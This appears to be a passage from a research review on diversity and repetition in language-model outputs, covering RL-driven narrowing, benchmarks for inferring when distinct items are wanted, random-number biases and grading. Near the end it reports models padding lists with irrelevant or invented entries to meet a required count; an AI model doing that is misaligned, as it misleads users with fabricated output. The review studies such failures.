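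For a group of solutions with rewards *r*ᵢ, DMPO sets each solution's target share in proportion to exp(*r*ᵢ/α) and penalizes the squared difference between that target and the model's current share. If the model gives one of two equally good solutions four times the share of the other, training pushes it toward an even split. But DMPO doesn't measure how similar solutions are, so two wordings of the same solution each get their own share, and an idea that the model can phrase in many ways still gets a larger total share than an idea with one phrasing.

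DMPO scored 43.9 percent for quality, compared with 40.1 percent for GRPO, on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. This fits the researchers' expectation that a model that keeps exploring will find better solutions. The result is only indirect evidence of variety, since the score doesn't count how many different solutions the model can produce.

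In the annotation method, each document in the first stage of training comes with a short description of its topic, field, events and people, and the model learns to write the description before the text. The examples in the later imitation stage also have descriptions, but the model's errors on these descriptions don't affect its training. The model therefore learns to write a good response to a given description without learning to prefer the narrow range of subjects in the examples.

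To measure the effect on stories, the researchers had a language model label eight features of each one, such as its setting and genre, then calculated how evenly the labels were spread. Their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, kept about 85 percent of the variety that normal imitation training would have removed. Among ordinary Qwen and Llama models, larger ones lost more variety, and in the researchers' own training runs the loss grew with the number of examples. This supports the finding from Olmo that imitation can remove a lot of variety before reinforcement learning begins. A developer has to add descriptions from the start, so the method can't repair an existing model.

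### Why equal rewards can still favor one solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even when every correct solution earns the same reward. Suppose a puzzle has two solutions, which a model finds 30 and 20 percent of the time. In 16 attempts it will find the first about five times and the second about three. Each success gets the same boost, so the first solution gets more in total and becomes more common in the next round. Eventually the second stops appearing, and training can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces.

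Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, such as coloring a network so that connected points have different colors. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses. The researchers then calculate

1 − (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …),

where *q*ᵢ is solution *i*'s share of the correct answers. This is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. It is 50 percent for an even split between two solutions and 18 percent for a split of 90 to 10. Unlike a count of different correct answers, it doesn't automatically rise when a model becomes more accurate.

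Qwen2.5-3B's solutions became less varied after reinforcement learning in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and training method that the study tested. The number of programming problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. In Olmo, by contrast, reinforcement learning alone had left 93 percent of the variety. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and the Olmo study measured differences in meaning rather than in exact solutions.

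Seven commercial and open models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also very repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at one set of coloring problems, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. More attempts helped little, as 512 attempts on programming problems with several hundred possible solutions produced between one and four different solutions.

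Re:Max saves one example of each correct solution that the model finds during training and regularly trains the model on all the saved examples with equal weight. The model therefore practices a solution that appeared once as much as one that appeared a hundred times. Adding this step to an existing training method improved accuracy and variety on average for three sizes of small model. On harder coloring problems, for example, the effective number of solutions rose from 1.04 to 1.55, a large relative gain but still fewer than two. Re:Max can't save a solution that the model never finds, and it needs a program that can distinguish between solutions, which exists for colorings but not for bakery names.

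### Learning when different items are wanted

A model can become very good at producing different items without learning when to do so. With MoDA, the model gives its usual kind of answer when the prompt contains no role, so a person or another program has to decide when to use the roles. The other methods reward or protect variety for every prompt the developer includes in training. If those prompts included "Print fifty copies of this label", a reward for variety would wrongly teach the model to vary the labels.

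Jain and colleagues decide how responses should differ before asking for variety. A model first assigns the request to one of eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference, and the system adds that definition to the prompt. For a math problem, the solution methods should differ but the final answer should stay the same, while for a question with one correct answer, nothing should differ. When language models used these definitions to judge whether responses differed, their judgments correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.94. None of the categories covers requests for copies of a label or a sample of survey answers.

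Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained models to infer unstated meaning. In one of their examples, someone answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?", and the model has to work out that this means yes. The researchers assembled about 66,200 examples of questions with indirect answers, each with one explanation that leads to the correct interpretation and another that leads to the wrong one.

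GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations. When asked to defend the wrong interpretation, it usually defended the right one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for faulty reasoning, such as treating the reply about birds as irrelevant. The researchers trained three small models either to imitate the correct explanations or to prefer them over the faulty ones. Training with explanations raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage points compared with training on the yes-or-no labels alone. The improvement was 16.1 percent on related tasks outside the training data. Imitation usually worked better than preference training.

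These results suggest that a model learns more from the reason for an interpretation than from the interpretation alone. But the data cover only yes-or-no answers, so they don't show that the same training would work for counting requests. A model trained on preferences could also learn to recognize the wording of the templates instead of the faulty reasoning.

### What preference data for counting requests would need

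To learn when repeats are acceptable, a model needs pairs of requests that differ only in whether they allow repeats. Both requests in a pair should have the same two candidate answers, with a different one preferred for each request.

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| My guests are Anna, Ben, Anna and Clara. List their names so I can print a badge for each guest. | Anna, Ben, Anna, Clara | Anna, Ben, Clara |
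| My guests are Anna, Ben, Anna and Clara. List their names so I can avoid them when I name my baby. | Anna, Ben, Clara | Anna, Ben, Anna, Clara |
| Write ten customer names so I can test whether my program merges duplicates. | Ten names with two repeats | Ten different names |
| Write ten customer names so I can pick one for a character in my novel. | Ten different names | Ten names with two repeats |

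Reversing the preference between two requests keeps a model from succeeding by always favoring variety or always favoring copies. Preference training usually turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that one beats the other. If a model gives the answer with repeats the same probability *p* of winning for both requests, its training score for the two requests together is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. The model therefore can't do better than random guessing unless it uses the words that differ between the requests.

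Those words need to vary too, because if every request for repeats contained "copies" or "badge", the model could learn a list of words instead of the reasoning. The deciding clue should sometimes be the purpose, as in the table, and sometimes the verb or an earlier message. The answers with repeats should also include near-copies, such as Golden Crust and Goldencrust, so that the model learns which differences matter to the asker. Short explanations could also help, for example that a novelist will use only one of the names. Explanations for the rejected answers should be equally well written, to avoid the weakness of the templates.

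Some requests shouldn't be part of a reversed pair. Adding "repeats are fine" to a request for bakery names, for example, doesn't change which answer is better. The data also need plenty of ordinary requests with no special clue, because most people who ask for ten names want different ones. A model trained only on balanced pairs might learn that half of all such requests call for repeats.

Models need a different kind of training to produce random samples. Six rolls of a fair die show six different numbers about 1.5 percent of the time, so rejecting every such answer would teach the model that a possible result is wrong. The model is at fault only if it gives such answers too often. A developer would therefore have to collect many answers and reward the model for getting the proportions right, much as DMPO compares a group of solutions with a target.

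People will also disagree about some pairs, as the database annotators did about DISTINCT, so several people should judge each request independently. If they split evenly and a wrong guess would cause serious problems, the preferred answer could be a clarifying question.

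## Testing whether a system makes the inference

A developer who has prompted or trained a model to give distinct items also needs to know whether it does so at the right times. A diversity score can't show this, because a model that never repeats anything gets a perfect score even when the user wants copies.

Results from real models also show that variety and correct repetition are separate abilities. *UnpredictaBench* compares how many distinct answers seven models give on NoveltyBench with how well they draw random values in the right proportions. The correlation was −0.21, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with only seven models. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of the seven and had the lowest score for random draws.

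No published benchmark seems to test whether models infer that a request for many items means many different items. The closest experiments are about other kinds of unstated meaning, but they help in designing such a test.

### Tests of other unstated meanings

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make an inference and also stop making it. Three models from 2025 followed written instructions for placing colored blocks on a grid. Some instructions left out a color or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, without giving the yellow stack's height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks.

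Each model worked with two speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out details only when the natural inference was right. When Literal Lisa left out details, that inference was right in only four of twelve cases. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker wanted, so it could learn that Lisa's omissions were unreliable.

In a second experiment, the model could ask one question per instruction. It gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

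| Model | Made the inference with Pia | Made it with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |

*The last three columns come from the second experiment. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete.*

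All three models usually made the inference without any examples. GPT-5.1 and Gemini made it less often with Lisa, while Claude made it as often as before. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. Gemini's responses also stayed distrustful when Pia took over from Lisa, which was unusual among people who did the same task.

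The models didn't use this caution well when they could ask questions. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better when *p* is below 75 percent. The best strategy is to ask Pia nothing and, after a few mistakes, to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing, and Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything. Based on the averages in the table, a session would earn GPT-5.1 about 184 points, Gemini 166 and Claude 225. A model that asked only Lisa and made no mistakes would get 340. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost the advantage by asking questions it didn't need.

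People were more selective. Half of the human participants asked at least one question, although they received no answers. These participants asked questions about 37 percent of Lisa's instructions and 28 percent of Pia's.

A test using requests for multiple items should therefore check the list a model produces as well as its explanation of the request. A model might correctly explain that a print shop needs copies and still produce ten different designs.

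Other studies do ask models to interpret messages. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, had 51 people and five models decide whether each of 30 messages implied a need for information, a need for guidance or mainly a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" implies a need for guidance. GPT-4o chose the most common human label for 26 messages. GPT-3.5 did so for 10, about as many as expected from guessing.

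Hota and Jokinen then told models which kind of meaning a message carried before the models replied to it. People rated these replies as more relevant and of higher quality than ordinary ones. In a follow-up with ten pairs of replies, people preferred the informed replies in 67.6 percent of choices, though the researchers had picked pairs whose ratings differed widely. Because the models received a description of the implied meaning, these results measure how much knowing it helps, not how well models can infer it.

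A general hint in the prompt can improve interpretation. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, indirect requests and similar cases. Adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised every model's accuracy, by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points. Naming a theory without explaining it raised larger models' accuracy by 1 to 3 points. A test of counting requests should leave out such hints, because ordinary users don't supply them. A developer could add the hint in a separate run to see whether it is an easy way to reduce errors.

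Models do much worse when they have to discover the unstated requirement themselves. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models in simulated environments where a simple request came with hidden constraints, such as a privacy limit or a user's accessibility needs. The best model passed 48.3 percent of the 205 scenarios. The clue in a counting request may similarly be in an attached file or an earlier message, so some test items should put it there.

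### Matched requests

To test the counting inference, one can write sets of three requests with the same number and noun. In each set, repeats are unwanted in one request, wanted or expected in another, and the third leaves open whether they are wanted.

| Repeats unwanted | Repeats wanted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Write six labels for a starter set of spices. | Write six labels for the six jars of plum jam I made today. | Write six labels for my jam jars. |
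| Write ten lines that could open my wedding speech. | Write ten lines of "The cat sat" for my son to trace. | Write ten lines for my son to trace. |
| Give me twenty random numbers from 1 to 20 to set the playing order for twenty people. | Give me twenty random numbers from 1 to 20 to use as die rolls. | Give me twenty random numbers from 1 to 20. |

The noun is the same throughout a family, so a model has to use the purpose, as with the preference pairs for training. The request for die rolls differs slightly from the others in its column because its repeats should occur only as often as chance would produce them.

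People should judge the requests before any model answers them. Each judge should see only one request from a family, because the contrast between requests would reveal the test's purpose. The judge could imagine being the asker, look at one answer with repeats and one without, and say which would be acceptable, or whether they would want the system to ask first.

Judges will disagree about some requests, as BIRD's annotators and the raters in *Artificial Hivemind* did. In Hota and Jokinen's study, the most common label for one message got only 43 percent of the votes. Three judges are too few to detect a divided opinion, since three people drawn at random from an evenly split population will all agree a quarter of the time. If the test instead requires 16 of 20 judges to agree, a request that divides people evenly will pass as clear only about 1 percent of the time. Requests without that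 much agreement belong in the unclear column, whatever their writer intended.

The results need separate error rates, as four simple strategies show.

| Strategy | Unwanted repetition | Unwanted removal | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repeat | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always repeat | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the purpose | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

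A single accuracy score can hide a model's failure on one kind of request. If 90 of 100 clear requests call for different items, a model that never repeats anything scores 90 percent. The number of requests also matters, because a model that makes no mistakes on 100 requests of one kind could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent.

Every clear request also needs a version that states the requirement, such as "six different labels" or "the same label six times". A model may infer that the items should differ but still repeat some because the list is long. Suppose it repeats items in 12 percent of answers when the requirement is unstated and in 10 percent when it is stated. Most of its errors then have a cause other than a missed inference, and training it to infer what askers mean would help little.

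### Cancellations and clarifying questions

A model that makes the inference should also drop it when the user cancels it. The request for spice labels normally calls for six different ones, but if the user adds "they're all for cumin", the right answer is six copies. "Repeats are fine" only permits copies, so a model that responds with six cumin labels has mistaken permission for an instruction. The test should include both additions that require copies and additions that only permit them, and score the two separately.

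Some tests should cancel the inference after the model has answered, then give it a new task. For example, once the cumin labels are finished, the user might ask for six names for a spice shop, and the model should go back to giving different items. Gemini's lingering distrust in the block-building task suggests that some models may not switch back easily.

Questions need a cost, or a model can do well by asking about everything. In a pilot by Bila and colleagues, questions were free, and models asked one for almost every incomplete instruction. The right cost depends on the task. If a correct answer is worth *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and a question costs *c*, a model should ask when its best guess has a probability of being right below

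1 − *c*/(*g* + *l*).

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and asking a question loses 5. If six wrongly chosen labels on a screen lose only 2 points, because the user can try again, the model should ask when it is less than 58 percent sure. If a print run is scheduled and a mistake loses 90 points, it should ask when it is less than 95 percent sure. The share of human judges who favor a reading gives a rough estimate of the probability that it is right. If 16 of 20 judges would want copies, that estimate is 80 percent, so the model should write copies for the screen but ask before the print run.

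A test also can't label a request "unclear" in every setting, because whether the system should guess or ask depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. It may be fine to guess in a chat but better to ask before starting a print job based on the same request, so the prompt has to make those consequences clear.

### Twenty rolls of a 20-sided die

For most requests, a grader needs many answers to tell whether a model avoids repeats too much. A request for twenty rolls of a 20-sided die is an exception, because one answer can be enough.

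The probability that a particular face never comes up in 20 rolls is (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.358. The average number of different faces is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.358) ≈ 12.8.

The chance that 20 fair rolls of a 20-sided die all differ is 20!/20²⁰, or about 2 in 100 million, so a model that lists every number from 1 to 20 exactly once has almost certainly shuffled the numbers instead of simulating rolls. About 97 percent of fair sets of 20 rolls contain between 10 and 15 different numbers. A single answer with 16 different numbers is weak evidence, since that happens about 2 percent of the time, but an average of 16 over a hundred answers would clearly show that the model avoids repeats.

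West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a similar test by asking versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random lists most often contain three repeats, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 contain none. The base models' lists also most often contained three repeats. Models given any of four kinds of post-training most often produced lists with no repeats, at both sizes tested.

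A check of how often each number appeared would have missed this, because avoiding repeats within each list also evens out the totals. A model can therefore score better by making the mistake that the test should detect. West and Potts measured how far the overall frequencies were from even, with lower scores meaning closer to even. The larger base model scored 29.2, and one of its post-trained versions scored 18.3. These models date from 2024, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of avoiding its recent digits is a sign of the same tendency.

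Separate calls usually produce the opposite error, too many repeats. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that small open models assign to each number when asked for a random one, rather than estimating it from samples. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-trained models, the trained model's probabilities were less even. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly, but the trained version put nearly all of it on 17. Trained models also almost never chose the lowest or highest number and mostly avoided multiples of ten.

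Larger models from 2026 also have this problem. *UnpredictaBench* contains 448 problems that each require draws from a known distribution. A model makes 100 separate draws and passes unless a statistical test finds very strong evidence that they don't fit the distribution. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 32.6 percent of the problems, compared with 15.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking for ten values per call raised Nemotron's score by about 17 points, but asking for 35 raised it by only 6. A test of die rolls therefore has to fix the number of rolls per call, because the same model can repeat values too rarely in one format and too often in another.

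These biases can do practical harm. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security agent and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. If the models did this, an attacker who studied their choices would still succeed only 75 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server so rarely that an attack on it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions. The open model gpt-oss-120b put 54.6 percent of the correct answers at C and 4.5 percent at A.

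In both cases the prompt stated the required proportions, so the models failed at drawing random samples, not at inferring what the user wanted. One way to separate these failures in the die test is to let the model write a program. In Python, repeated calls to *random.randint* can return the same number twice, while *random.sample* applied to the numbers from 1 to 20 can't. A model that uses *random.sample* for die rolls has made the wrong inference, much like a system that adds DISTINCT to a query that shouldn't have it. If the model chooses *random.randint* but lists twenty different numbers when it has no access to code, it understands the request but can't sample well, and the remedy is to give it a random number generator.

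Human judges are useful for deciding whether a request allows repeats, but not for judging whether the result is random. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, a 2026 paper on automated psychology experiments, describes a known bias in which people regard a series of coin flips as more random when it switches between heads and tails more often than chance would produce. Judges with this bias would prefer a model that avoids repeats, so the grader should instead compare the rolls with the calculated probabilities.

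### Lists padded to reach the number

A model can also reach the required number by adding items that shouldn't be there. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to extract items, such as the requests in an email, from 558 real documents. The instructions included a schema, which formally describes the data a program expects. Some schemas set a minimum number of items, and many documents contained fewer than that.

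For documents with too few items to meet a minimum of three or five, 34.5 percent of the lists were too long when the schema gave no number. Adding the minimum raised this to 55.4 percent, even though no software enforced it. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained only one, a Qwen model returned that request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". The minimum had no such effect when the document held enough items.

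Most of this padding was real text from the document, and about half of the extra entries passed a check that they occurred there. The extra entries also differed from one another, so they would raise the list's distinctness score.

The remedies worked only partly. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items, which is a reason to be careful about giving the same permission in a prompt for bakery names. When software enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1 to 51.0 percent. Sending a short list back with an error message greatly increased padding, from 10 to 69 percent for one model. All the models had downloadable weights, and commercial ones may behave differently. Barali and Paudel cite another study in which GPT-5.5 invented items to meet a minimum in only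 3 of 20 trials.

A test should therefore include requests that a model cannot fulfill honestly. The Brontë sisters finished seven novels between them, so a model asked for ten should list those seven and note that there are no others. The next table shows what a model might add.

| Extra entry | What is wrong with it | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| *Jane Eyre*, a second time | Copy | Compare the text |
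| *Jane Eyre: An Autobiography* | Near-copy under the original title | Compare the works |
| *Cranford* | Real novel by Elizabeth Gaskell | Check the author |
| A made-up title | No such novel | Search a library catalog |

Three invented titles would bring this list's distinct count to ten, while the honest list has only seven. Checking only for repeats may also detect the problem late. According to Barali and Paudel, Ivgi and colleagues asked models in 2024 for 25 facts where at most ten existed. The models listed correct facts first, then invented ones, and only then began repeating items.

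### Errors in the grading

Automatic graders make some of these distinctions better than others. Barali and Paudel checked their program's labels for 400 entries against their own. The program was right about 98 percent of the entries it called true items and 85 percent of those it called real text of the wrong kind, but only 69 percent of those it called invented. It could measure the amount of padding more reliably than how much of that padding was fabricated.

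The correct number of items can be uncertain too. Barali and Paudel cleaned up earlier annotators' lists before using them, and the number of items stayed the same for only 76 percent of the documents. When they recounted 40 documents blind, one matched the cleaned list's count on 35 and the other on 38. A model that finds two requests in an email where the list has one may have padded its answer, or may have read the email differently. Prompts about a set of known size, such as the Brontë novels, avoid this problem.

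A developer who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. If the grader flags a share *d* of the lists that really contain repeats and a share *a* of those that don't, then

true error rate = (share flagged − *a*)/(*d* − *a*).

Suppose a grader flags 90 percent of faulty lists and 10 percent of good ones. If it flags 20 percent of a model's answers, the model's true error rate is about 12.5 percent. If it flags 10 percent, the model may have made no errors. Correcting for the grader's mistakes requires a separate set of hand-checked answers for each kind of request, because a grader that handles bakery names well may treat labels for cumin and coriander as near-copies.

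A language model used as a grader may also make the mistake it is supposed to find. If it assumes that every list should be varied, it will approve twenty different die rolls and mark down six identical jam labels. Ordinary code can grade both exactly, by comparing the labels character by character and counting how often each die face appears. A developer can use the language model only for cases that need judgment, such as whether two opening lines for a wedding speech make the same joke.
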